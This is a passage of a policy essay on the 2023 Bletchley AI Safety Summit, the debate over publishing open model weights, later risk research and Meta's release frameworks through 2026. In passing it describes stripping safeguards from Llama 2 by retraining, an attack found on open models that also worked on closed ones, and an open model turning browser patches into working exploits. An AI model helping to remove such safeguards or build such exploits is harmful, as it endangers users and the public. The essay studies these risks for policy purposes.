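Meta and its allies could claim success because the Declaration does not restrict anything they do. Publishing weights was lawful before the summit and remained lawful afterwards, so government inaction benefited anyone who wanted to release a model.

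The Declaration restricts nothing, so the absence of a rule against open release is poor evidence that advocates of openness won. They also failed to get a favorable mention into the text, even though the host had just called open release essential for innovation. ITPro judged at the time that open source had been "left out in the cold". The case that they won would be much stronger if an earlier draft had contained a warning about open release or a licensing clause, and if records showed that Meta, or a government sympathetic to Meta, got it removed.

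Liu's complaint suggests the opposite reading, that the closed companies won because governments adopted their way of describing the problem. The Declaration partly supports this. Its definition of the frontier resembles the Frontier Model Forum's, it gives developers a special responsibility, and it treats transparency as a matter of publishing plans. The companies benefited from having governments discuss AI in terms the companies already used.

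The companies got much less on substance. OpenAI and Microsoft had asked governments to introduce licensing, but the word doesn't appear in the Declaration. The draft became less alarming during the negotiations. Showing that the companies shaped the wording would require their comments on a draft followed by matching changes, or a clause about competition that was removed after a company objected.

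These two readings are partly compatible. The Declaration placed no restrictions on open developers in 2023, but its definition could cover them once their models became capable enough.

The remaining possibility is that governments disagreed about open models and left the subject out so that everyone could sign. Several had interests at stake. Mistral was based in France, whose digital minister had signed Mozilla's statement on openness. The United Arab Emirates had a state-backed laboratory that published its models. The United States had just begun a consultation and would not have wanted to take a position before it ended. The Declaration's wording also fits this explanation. The word "appropriate" occurs nine times, and the signatories twice acknowledged that policies may vary with national circumstances.

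At the 2026 summit in New Delhi, nearly 90 countries and international organisations agreed on a sentence about open-source AI. Mittal (2026), in *Outlooks on Open-Source Innovation at the India AI Impact Summit 2026*, explained that they did not need to share the same interests to do so. Some saw openness as a route to development, others as a way to depend less on American and Chinese companies, and others as a help in coordinating complex systems. Governments at Bletchley could perhaps have found similar wording.

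But the New Delhi sentence is about applications and comes under the heading of economic growth. It does not address the question that divided people in 2023, whether a developer should be free to publish the weights of a model that might be dangerous. Governments can agree that open source is useful and still avoid that question, so the sentence is weaker evidence against the third reading than it first appears.

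Avoidance seems the most plausible of the three explanations, mainly because it explains why the Declaration neither restricts nor endorses open release. It is still an inference from the wording and from what governments stood to gain or lose. The successive drafts and each government's written comments on them could test it. They would confirm it if they showed that one group asked for a warning about open release, another asked for praise of it, and the UK dropped the subject. If they showed that nobody had raised the subject, the summit's narrow scope would be the better explanation, since there would have been nothing to avoid.

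## Records and recollections of the talks

The Declaration did not mention open models, but people at Bletchley argued about them. A week after the summit, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Matt Clifford, one of its two lead organisers, where agreement had been hardest to reach. He would not describe the negotiations, but he named three themes on which big questions remained unanswered, listing open source first. "It came up in the communiqué and the roundtables," he said.

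The communiqué was the Declaration. Its final text doesn't mention open source, so Clifford presumably meant the drafting. His answer supports the idea that governments disagreed about open source and dropped it, but doesn't prove it, because he didn't say which governments wanted what or whether anyone proposed a sentence about it.

### Seven references in the first day's summaries

The UK government published summaries of the first day's eight roundtables on 1 November, the day they took place. Officials discussed the points with each chair but named no other speakers and rarely indicated how many people held a view. *Policy Updates*, the government's index of the summit's documents, lists statements and summaries but no transcript. Outsiders therefore have the points the government selected as important.

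The first day's summaries contain seven references to open models, which sounds like more than it is.

| Roundtable | References | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 2: sudden jumps in capability | 4 | One in the description of the topic, three in a single point on benefits and dangers |
| 6: national policymakers | 1 | Description of the topic only |
| 7: the international community | 1 | Open-source models can spread quickly |
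| 8: the scientific community | 1 | Open and closed release need discussion |

The two topic descriptions had appeared almost word for word in the programme that the UK government published on 16 October, so they are evidence of what the organisers planned, not of what anyone said. The other five references come from three passages.

The most substantial passage comes from Roundtable 2, which Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired. Officials recorded that "open access" models have benefits such as transparency and help for researchers, but that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model after its release, which "merits particular concern" about misuse. The passage ends with a call for an open discussion to balance the risks and benefits.

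That argument applies only to models with dangerous capabilities. The summary does not indicate whether participants thought any existing open model was dangerous enough to worry about, or how a developer should find out before release.

One remark from Roundtable 7 was that the number of countries hosting frontier systems would rise rapidly, "including open-source models which can quickly spread". Someone worried about terrorists would read this as a warning, but a country with no AI laboratory of its own might welcome it. The wording also seems to count open models among frontier systems, although the government had predicted a week earlier that open models would stay behind the frontier. The sentence is loosely written, so this implication may be unintentional.

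The scientists at Roundtable 8 wanted to discuss open and closed release "but not too heatedly", and thought that model size mattered. The quoted phrase suggests that the subject had already caused heated arguments. The point about size hints at a compromise in which developers could release small models freely while large ones faced more scrutiny, much as Sam Altman had proposed in May.

Two other ideas from Roundtable 8 bear on open models in opposite ways. The scientists wanted "non-removable off switches", which a developer could hardly guarantee in a model that other people run and modify on their own machines. They also warned against the concentration of power that had come with the internet. Their chair, Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, said on a livestream that evening that power had ended up with very few people, and that "if we can, we need to avoid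 that happening again", according to Computer Weekly. The objectors shared this fear, although McLean did not connect it with open models.

Roundtable 6 stands out because its summary mentions neither licensing nor open-source models, although both were part of its topic. Officials recorded that regulation and innovation should go hand in hand, and gave product safety laws and sandboxes (schemes in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision) as examples of rules that can help innovation. Perhaps the participants ran out of time, or perhaps they disagreed and the officials left the disagreement out.

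Officials were willing to record strong proposals. They noted talk of a possible pause in some aspects of frontier development at Roundtable 3, and at Roundtable 5 the view that company policies "don't replace the need for governments to set standards and regulate". If the closed companies won much support for licensing at Roundtable 6, it is a little surprising that the summary does not mention it.

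The first day's summaries lean mildly towards caution about open models. The only passage of any length on the subject acknowledges some benefits but focuses on the danger. None of the summaries record anyone wanting to ban open release.

The summary of Roundtable 1, on deliberate misuse, does not mention open models. Its example of present danger was "GPT4 and equivalents", which the officials recorded as making attacks slightly easier for less sophisticated people. Since GPT-4 was a closed model, open models seem to have caused special concern at the summit because nobody can undo a release, rather than because of evidence that people were misusing them more.

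### The second day and the overall summary

None of the UK government's three second-day roundtable summaries mentions open models or licensing. This is only weak evidence that nobody raised them, because the summaries cover only the sessions that Oliver Dowden, Michelle Donelan and James Cleverly chaired. Meta and Mistral joined the prime minister's separate session. The government published a statement on testing for that session but no summary of the discussion.

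The UK government returned to the subject in its summary of the whole summit, published on 2 November. It recorded "a debate about open-source models", noting that such models might pose particular safety risks but might also promote innovation and transparency, including about safety techniques. This is more even-handed than the passage from Roundtable 2, which did not mention innovation. The summary lists the debate among eight subjects that participants wanted to take up again at later summits.

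Officials also noted in the same document that participants had discussed market concentration and monopolisation. This was the objectors' economic worry, but the officials did not link it to open models.

### What participants remembered

Dame Wendy Hall, the computer scientist who had compared open release to handing out a template for a nuclear bomb, said there was "no real consensus" at the roundtables she attended. She still thought the case for open source was a bit like saying anyone could have a gun, but added that if governments banned it, "all the power goes to the big companies". That concession carries some weight because she had no obvious reason to help Meta's case.

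Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, quoted a similar account from Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. Whittlestone thought the summit had covered too many topics to discuss open source in detail. People in her discussions largely agreed on the need to move beyond a choice between open and closed, but they disagreed about what should replace it.

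Delegates split up among four roundtables at a time, so one person could probably follow only two of the eight. Vidushi Marda, a delegate from the non-profit REAL ML, told Perrigo that most of the consequential decisions were "pretty opaque to us, even though we are in the room".

The official summaries name no companies, so they do not show what Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face or EleutherAI argued. Ciaran Martin, the former cyber security chief, attended the first day and described it in an essay for the Blavatnik School of Government. He wrote of a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" between people who feared that AI could wipe out humanity and optimists with a fairly benign view of its dangers. In his account, Meta's Yann LeCun argued the optimists' case on the science and its Nick Clegg argued it on the politics. Martin placed himself between the two groups, closer to the optimists.

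Martin described Meta as mainly disputing how dangerous AI is. He did not describe an argument about publishing weights. He listed regulatory capture among the challenges still to come, since governments needed to work with the technology giants without entrenching them. He thought the UK had managed this "reasonably well" at Bletchley.

The Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, told Computer Weekly about a tension she noticed in the closed sessions. She said companies wanted more time to test and study their models before governments regulated, but also wanted to put products on the market. She came away wanting regulation "as fast as we can". This is one minister's impression and she named no firms, but her account of companies asking for more time does not fit LeCun's picture of rivals pressing for strict rules.

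Some of the clearest support for open models came from governments. ITPro reported that Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of technology, called for countries to make AI technologies available to the public "under open-source terms". He presented this as a way to share knowledge and narrow the gap between countries. The Declaration that China signed did not mention this proposal.

Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, told reporters that there was "a very high bar to restrict open source in any way". He pointed to tiny start-ups that had used open source to become billion-dollar companies within months. In *5 Takeaways from the UK's AI Safety Summit*, Wodecki (2023) quoted Dowden's other reason, that open source would help AI spread to the developing world.

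Dowden's remark about a high bar makes it hard to describe the host as hostile to open models. But he was speaking to journalists, and he neither made a promise nor announced a policy. The summary of the session he chaired on priorities for the next five years does not mention open source.

Clifford answered the charge of capture when he spoke to MPs. Katherine Fletcher, a member of the committee, worried that safety checks might become so expensive that only big developers could afford them. Clifford agreed that this was "a huge risk" and said that was why the summit had put the burden on those who build the most powerful models. He argued that a small business would use somebody else's model and would benefit from knowing that its maker had tested it. He described the companies giving governments access as "seven very large corporations".

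This answer works well for a small firm that builds a product on top of GPT-4, but less well for one that builds models. Clifford told the MPs that small and medium-sized businesses were not going to build models, but the organisers had invited Mistral, a start-up that did, and his "seven" did not include it.

### The argument at the AI Fringe

People outside the summit were having the same argument at the AI Fringe, a programme of events that ran alongside it. Amanda Brock of OpenUK, the open technology group that was not on the summit's guest list, argued that if many services depend on one company's model, a failure at that company can bring them all down at once. She said open models reduce this dependence and are also far more transparent.

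The government had raised a similar danger in its paper on future risks, but the chairs' summaries do not mention it. Brock's argument has a weakness, because people who all build on the same open model share its faults too.

Brock also complained about the quality of the debate. People at the recent party conferences had told her that governments needed to regulate open source, but when she asked what open source was, "they could not answer that question". She represented businesses that rely on open technology, so she had an interest in making her opponents look ill-informed. But loose language was common in the wider debate too. Clifford told MPs that open source meant publishing the full model along with the code used in training, a definition that many of the models in dispute would not have met.

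Peter Cihon, a policy manager at the code-sharing site GitHub, suggested that people argue more carefully by asking first how much AI adds to an existing danger, such as misinformation, and then how much further risk an open release adds. Roundtable 1 had roughly answered the first question when it judged that GPT-4 made attacks slightly easier. The official summaries do not answer the second, which was the question that divided Meta from its critics.

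Cihon thought regulation was "needed today". He wanted governments to regulate high-risk uses closely, whether the model behind them was open or proprietary, and cited the EU's AI Act as an example. His employer, GitHub, belongs to Microsoft, whose president had asked Congress for licensing, so people within the same company did not always agree on this subject.

### Surman and Donelan look back

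Mark Surman and a co-author, who had both signed the joint statement on openness, assessed the summit in Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* on 7 November 2023. They welcomed signs that it had moved beyond existential risk, but found its dominant ideas "less encouraging" than President Biden's executive order. They thought the summit had not gone far enough because it relied on companies to regulate themselves, which they did not consider governance at all, and had gone too far in its "nods" towards licensing large language models.

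The official record only modestly supports the complaint about licensing. Licensing was on the programme, and some participants suggested "gates" before deployment, but neither was adopted. Surman and his co-author also warned that some people were using the fear of existential risk to propose measures that would shut down open-source AI, but the examples they cited, including Altman's testimony in May, were from outside the summit.

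They were more cautious about openness than many of its advocates. They wrote that open source was not a panacea and could even help concentrate power further "if it's not done right". They wanted governments to explore responsible ways of releasing models before shutting anything down, and praised the American consultation on open weights as a way to do so.

Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, played down the dispute. At the Brookings Institution's *AI Safety Beyond the UK Summit* (2023), an event in Washington on 13 November, she said that open source was "discussed a bit". She said it had big advantages and helped "to equalize AI", but that there were also concerns and "we weren't going to solve that problem" in two days.

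Donelan's "a bit" does not fit well with Clifford's account, and other participants remembered a great deal of discussion. The difference may be due to which sessions she attended. She chaired Roundtable 5 on the first day and chaired or co-chaired two sessions on the second, and the summaries of those three sessions do not mention open models. She also had a reason to make the summit sound harmonious, because she had helped to run it, and she told the same audience that it had not failed in any sense.

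Donelan wanted more research before governments chose what she called the right mitigations and guardrails. She expected Yoshua Bengio's scientific report and the new British and American safety institutes to "delve into that question".

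## Research on the risks of open-weight models

The research mostly supports the objectors on the open models that existed in November 2023, since nobody had shown that releasing them made a mass-casualty attack more likely. It supports them much less on later models, because open models can now do serious cyberattack work and developers still have no reliable way to keep safeguards in place after release. The best trial on biology used models that are now more than a year old.

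### What researchers knew at the time of the summit

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made the fullest case for caution in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They argued that some models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. They also thought that open release had so far brought large net benefits, and that the models of 2023 arguably did not pose the most extreme risks. None of them listed an AI developer as an affiliation.

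*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that publishing the code of ordinary software tends to help defenders more than attackers, because outsiders find bugs and a patch fixes them. It predicted that releasing very capable models would favour attackers, because flaws in a model take a long time to study and often have no simple fix, and malicious users have good reason not to install one. The paper suggested that staged release and supervised access for researchers could provide many of the benefits of openness with less risk. It also called for governments to enforce safety measures when the stakes were high enough and listed licensing as one way to do so, which meant licensing had support outside the closed companies.

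Seger and colleagues avoided the word "frontier" because a model can fall behind the best ones and still be dangerous. The Bletchley Declaration's definition excludes such models. Their paper was a forecast, and they ran no experiment to test it.

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, came closer to a test by recruiting 17 people around Boston, from complete novices to graduate students in biology. Each had one to three hours with two versions of Llama 2, Meta's original and one without its safeguards. The participants posed as terrorists who wanted the 1918 influenza virus, which the researchers chose partly because people today have considerable immunity to it.

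The original model almost always refused to help, while the altered one almost always tried. The altered model invented references and facts, which wasted a lot of the participants' time. No participant obtained all the information needed, but one came very close. The study confirmed that other people can remove a model's safeguards once its weights are public.

The experiment could not show how much the model had helped, because everyone could use both versions and search the web, and no comparison group had the web alone. The participant who came close might have done as well with a search engine. Gopal and colleagues answered that they had never claimed the information was unavailable elsewhere. They argued that a model makes it quicker to find and understand, and that people are more likely to attempt what looks easy. That is plausible, but a comparison group would have tested it. Someone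 with a plan would also still need the laboratory skill to carry it out.

Gopal and colleagues also thought that current models had arguably not crossed the dangerous threshold. Both papers thus conceded roughly what Nick Clegg had said about Llama 2 and what Meta had reported from its own tests, which it barely described, but they disagreed with Meta about what would happen next.

### Marginal risk, with a worked example

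Kapoor and colleagues proposed a way to measure marginal risk, which is the risk with an open release minus the risk from existing tools. Researchers should first name the threat and the likely attackers, then describe the existing risk and defences. Next they should show what risk an open model adds, assess how easily new defences could deal with it, and state their assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They found no evidence of marginal risk in Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks or in Gopal and colleagues' study. They added that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong. Their co-authors included people from Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, who had an interest in the outcome, but they explained their grades, so readers can check them against the studies.

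As a hypothetical example, suppose that 20 cyberattacks of a certain kind succeed each year using search engines and existing software, and that a new open model would raise this to 50. The model's marginal risk is 30 successful attacks a year. If an equally capable closed model is already on sale, the open model's marginal risk depends on how well the closed model's developer stops attackers from using it.

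| Already available (invented figures) | Attacks a year without the open release | With it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines and existing software | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| The same, plus a closed model whose safeguards prevent 20% of the 30 extra attacks | 44 | 50 | 6 |
| The same, plus a closed model whose safeguards prevent 90% of them | 23 | 50 | 27 |

Developers of open models often argue that a closed model can already do the same things. Judging by the table, this argument is good only when the closed model is easy to abuse. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that closed models are safe, because their safeguards can fail.

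Participants at Roundtable 2 worried that open releases are irreversible, which matters in later years. If a developer releases the open model while the closed model's safeguards prevent only 20% of the extra attacks, the release adds 6 attacks in the first year. If the closed company then improves its safeguards to prevent 90%, attacks would fall to 23 a year without the open model, but they stay at 50 because its weights are in circulation. The release therefore adds 27 attacks in each of the next four years, for a five-year total of 114, rather than the 30 that the first year's figure would suggest. Better defences, such as more secure software, would reduce that total, but nobody knows at the time of release how soon they will arrive.

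Another problem with comparing each model only with those already available is that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. In the example, ten releases that each added 5 attacks a year would raise the total from 20 to 70, although each would seem only slightly riskier than the one before.

OpenAI used this kind of comparison in 2025, before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models. According to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, the company trained a version to perform malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. The paper calls the approach sensible but objects that the standard changes as other models improve, and that no outsider oversaw the decision.

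Kapoor and colleagues assessed two kinds of misuse themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for the automated discovery of software flaws, as of early 2024, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image models can run on a laptop, users can adapt them to depict a particular person, and there were already real victims. Much of this material came from offshoots of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion. Meta and its rivals hardly argued about this harm, although it was one of the best-documented harms from open weights in 2023.

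### The report that Bletchley commissioned

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, is the second edition of the scientific report that governments backed at Bletchley. More than 100 experts contributed. The writing group included Elizabeth Seger, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, who led the main papers on each side of the earlier argument about evidence.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the benefits of releasing an open-weight model may outweigh the added risk if the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. Tse and colleagues, whose framework comes partly from an open-weight developer, cite this judgement but leave out the condition about capability, which makes it sound much more favourable to open release than it is. For more capable models, the report calls for pre-release testing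 that accounts for the possibility that people will retrain the model afterwards.

It also found that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new closed models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If those safeguards work, they increase the marginal risk of releasing an equally capable open model, as in the last row of the table above.

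Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, observed that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but warned against taking this as evidence of safety. That warning goes slightly too far, because years without a catastrophe are some evidence that the models available then were safe, though they are poor evidence about a much more capable, unreleased model.

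### How far open models trail closed ones

In 2023, the gap between open-weight and closed models was wide. SemiAnalysis, a technology newsletter, combined four tests into one score and gave 39.9 to Llama 2 and 75.7 to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was no longer OpenAI's best model.

More recent estimates express the gap as the number of months since a closed model first performed as well as today's best open one. Using an index that combines many tests, the research group Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and, in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), at four months for the period since January 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government announced at Bletchley under an earlier name, measured hacking ability alone in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Epoch AI published its own cyber estimate in October 2026, listed in its *Open-weight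 models*.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024, as cited by Özcan and colleagues | Various tasks | 5 to 22 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, June 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

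The gap between open and closed models is clearly smaller than in 2023, but it has not followed a single trend since 2025. The gap in general capability widened slightly, while the gap AISI measured in cyber capability shrank. Most of the experts in the government's 2023 paper on future risks correctly expected open models to stay behind the frontier, but the lag has been only months. Risk can rise even if that lag holds steady, because an open model six months behind the frontier in 2026 can do far more than the best closed model could in 2023.

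AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. It tested GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI, on a simulated company network where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got roughly a third of the way through, about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. The simulated network had no defenders, so real ones would be harder to attack.

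In a more worrying result from October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, the next version, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues based their low estimate of the risk from software flaws on the assumptions that defenders would keep better tools than attackers and invest in using them, and that the balance between the two sides would not change dramatically. The lag suggests that defenders still have better tools. But in the Firefox case, users were exposed while they waited for the update, even though defenders had already found and fixed the flaws. The case was a test and involved no real attacks, and it doesn't show how much GLM 5.3 added to what a skilled person or a closed model could do. Even so, it is much stronger evidence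 for caution than anything available in 2023.

Z.AI took precautions before releasing the weights of GLM 5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, the company first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives defenders some warning, but Epoch AI's result suggests that it did not remove the model's dangerous ability.

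### Safeguards that might last

Developers of open models can't rely on monitoring, so they need safeguards that persist in the model itself. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reviews the options and finds that none guarantees protection.

The most promising option is to leave harmful material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In experiments with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, AISI found that this was more than ten times as effective at resisting later tampering as defences added after training, without a significant loss of performance. EleutherAI publishes its own models, so an open developer was helping to solve the problem that critics of openness had raised.

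Tse and colleagues note that a model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information if somebody supplies it, and that researchers don't yet know which training material produces which abilities. Filtering is probably hardest where a harmful skill is nearly the same as a useful one. For example, a model that knows nothing about software flaws would not be much use for fixing them.

AISI also gave high priority to audits in which testers have full access to the model before release and can examine what it can do after modification. Meta could have adopted both measures in 2023 and still released its models openly.

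### The 2026 biology trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) included the kind of comparison missing from Gopal and colleagues' study. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups: 76 used only the internet, and 77 could also use leading AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked individually on five laboratory tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence.

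Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference far too small to be meaningful. On the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

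This is good evidence that a mid-2025 chatbot could not turn an ordinary person into a competent virologist in two months. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. On the main result alone, AI might have cut the chance of success by three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6.

The trial also provides little evidence about later models. Participants struggled partly because the models gave them wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and better models may make fewer such mistakes. The participants were novices, so the results might differ for people with some training.

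The trial bears even less directly on open release, because every model in it was closed. Hong and colleagues used versions without the usual safety classifiers, separate filters that screen for dangerous requests, so the conditions were closer to those of an open model. Open models trail closed ones by months, so they have probably reached the general level of the models in the trial, and the result is a rough guide to what they would do for a novice. It is a poorer guide to a model that somebody has adapted for biology, which open weights make possible.

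The trial may overstate the risk of open release because it compared people who had AI with people who had none. The marginal risk of a new open model is the risk it adds when people can already use closed models and older open ones, which could be smaller than the whole effect of AI.

### Whether openness makes AI safer

The objectors said that open models let outsiders find faults and do independent safety research. This benefit should also be judged by how much an open release adds to what researchers could do through an API or with special access from a closed company.

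Open weights help some research a great deal. Studying how a model works internally requires access to its weights, which an API doesn't provide. Kapoor and colleagues list studies that relied on open models, including work on the inner workings of language models, the marking of AI-generated text and the protection of private data. They also note that closed developers regularly retire old models, which makes earlier experiments impossible to repeat. AISI, which has had privileged access to closed models, says that some of its own safety research needs open weights. Its statement is better evidence than Meta's because AISI has no commercial interest in the matter.

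The same study can be evidence of both the benefits and the risks of open models. In 2023, researchers used open models to discover an attack that also worked on closed ones, including GPT-4 and Claude. Kapoor and colleagues cite the study as an example of research that open models make possible. Seger and colleagues cite it as a danger, because releasing one model can expose weaknesses in others. Both descriptions are fair, and whether such a discovery helps more than it harms depends on whether companies can fix the weakness before people exploit it.

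The argument that open weights help outsiders find flaws is less well tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that wider access makes it more likely, but not certain, that someone will find a model's flaws. Kapoor and colleagues favour rigorous comparison for the risks but offer no equivalent comparison for this benefit. None of the studies they cite measures how many serious faults outsiders found in open models that they would have missed through an API. Kapoor and colleagues also note that weights reveal little about a model's training data, which some research on bias requires.

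Evidence on the economic effects is also limited. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy, so they had to argue from the value of open-source software. Kapoor and colleagues expected open models to increase competition among companies that build on them, but not among the few firms that supply the chips and computing power.

Safety research is a strong reason to release open models, but it does not justify every release. Much of the work needs an open model of reasonable quality, and researchers already have many. A new release adds most when the model behaves in ways that older open models don't, but the dangers of such models are often the hardest to judge in advance. Seger and colleagues proposed giving selected researchers deep access to these models without publishing the weights, though they accepted that this has shortcomings. A particularly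 relevant one is that if developers choose the researchers, a closed company can control who examines its models.

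## What companies and governments did afterwards

Both camps made forecasts in 2023 that later events could prove wrong. Meta's executives implied that the company would keep publishing its models, arguing that dangerous ones did not exist yet and that openness made AI safer. LeCun and Ng expected talk of catastrophe to lead to licensing rules that would crush open development. If the closed companies wanted strict rules to shut out rivals, they could be expected to support them when a legislature voted.

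### Meta sets conditions for withholding a model

A month after the summit, Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance, a campaign group for open AI with more than 50 founding members. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, addressed misuse, which LeCun had mostly avoided. He argued that governments and large companies have more computing power than criminals, so if everyone has similar models, the large actors can keep the small ones in check. Time quoted Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, who replied that not all large actors are benevolent. Zuckerberg's argument also applies to some dangers better than others. A bank with more computing power than a fraudster can screen more transactions, but extra computing does much less to stop somebody who has already made a pathogen.

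In May 2024, at the follow-up summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Meta, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, a Chinese company now called Z.AI. They promised to publish thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. A company that considered AI catastrophe preposterous would have had little reason to sign, except for public relations.

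In February 2025, Meta followed up with a Frontier AI Framework that has three levels of risk (Meta, 2025). Meta would release a "moderate"-risk model. It would not release a "high"-risk model, which significantly helps someone towards a catastrophic attack, until safeguards had lowered the risk. If a model reached the "critical" level, where it would "uniquely enable" such an attack and no safeguard could prevent it, Meta would stop development. The company's submission to Bletchley had contained nothing like this. Meta did not present the framework as a retreat, and in its announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, it called open-sourcing AI "not optional" if America was to keep its lead.

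In the framework, Meta accepts that some models would be too dangerous to release, but only under narrow conditions. The harm must have a causal path that Meta can simulate, be catastrophic, be impossible to cause with existing tools, and be either immediate or beyond remedy. The framework is Meta's most formal safety document, and it covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, the kind of danger that the company's representatives at Bletchley had played down. It leaves out deepfakes and election interference, even though Nick Clegg had wanted governments to concentrate on nearer harms of that sort.

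The word "uniquely" is also restrictive. A model that made a biological attack much easier, but not newly possible, would not count as critical, and Meta could argue that a model no more helpful than a rival's would not count either. Meta changed this in a second version, its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

| | February 2025 | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
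| Main test of danger | Would the model "uniquely enable" an attack? | Could it "substantially contribute" to one? |
| What counts as a new harm | One that existing tools could not cause | One that existing tools could not cause without general-purpose AI |
| Rule at the high level | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Rule at the critical level | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
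| Open release | Meta intends to continue it | Meta shares weights when its own process allows |

The new labels for the high and critical levels change little at the high level, although they look like a retreat. Under both versions, Meta withholds a high-risk model until safeguards reduce its risk to moderate. The change in what counts as a new harm matters more. It makes the framework stricter, because under the old wording any capable model already on the market could make Meta's next one look harmless by comparison.

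Adding loss of control is the larger concession. Meta defined it as a situation in which people lose, and cannot feasibly regain, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down powerful AI systems, and it assumed that catastrophe would eventually follow. LeCun had ridiculed much the same idea, but he left Meta in late 2025, so the addition shows a change in the company's position and not necessarily in his. It also gives little reason to oppose open release in particular, because Meta thought loss of control might be about as likely with any kind of deployment, including internal use.

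Meta still judges its own models. The second version leaves the decision to the company's chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk. But in August 2026, Zuckerberg said an independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

### Which models Meta published

Meta's release policy changed more than its rhetoric did. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, reported that Zuckerberg expected Meta to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" as it approached superintelligence, or AI that surpasses people. In April 2026, Meta released its new flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed model. In August, it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop, and promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2. The same day, Zuckerberg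 published a 6,500-word essay arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, which Fortune (2026) read as a jab at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Meta kept the promise on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion parameters, which a determined enthusiast can run at home on two linked Apple desktop computers. Meta was again publishing powerful models, though not its best one. Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3, its most capable model at the time, in early September without deciding whether to publish the weights.

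A delay like this might be prudent, because the developer can watch how people use the closed version before making an irreversible release, much as Seger and colleagues had recommended. It is also good business. Meta gave up little by giving models away in 2023, but it has more to lose now that it offers models to developers through an API. Its *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (November 2026) compares the cost of a new model with that of Anthropic's and OpenAI's small ones.

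Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because its weights would be public, and reported that the model met the thresholds for release. Like the tests in Meta's 2023 submission, this result is reassuring only if it did not depend on refusals that users can train away. Meta now calls the model "open-weight". Its licence has "limited commercial terms", which let many developers use the model free of charge but still give Meta some control over who profits.

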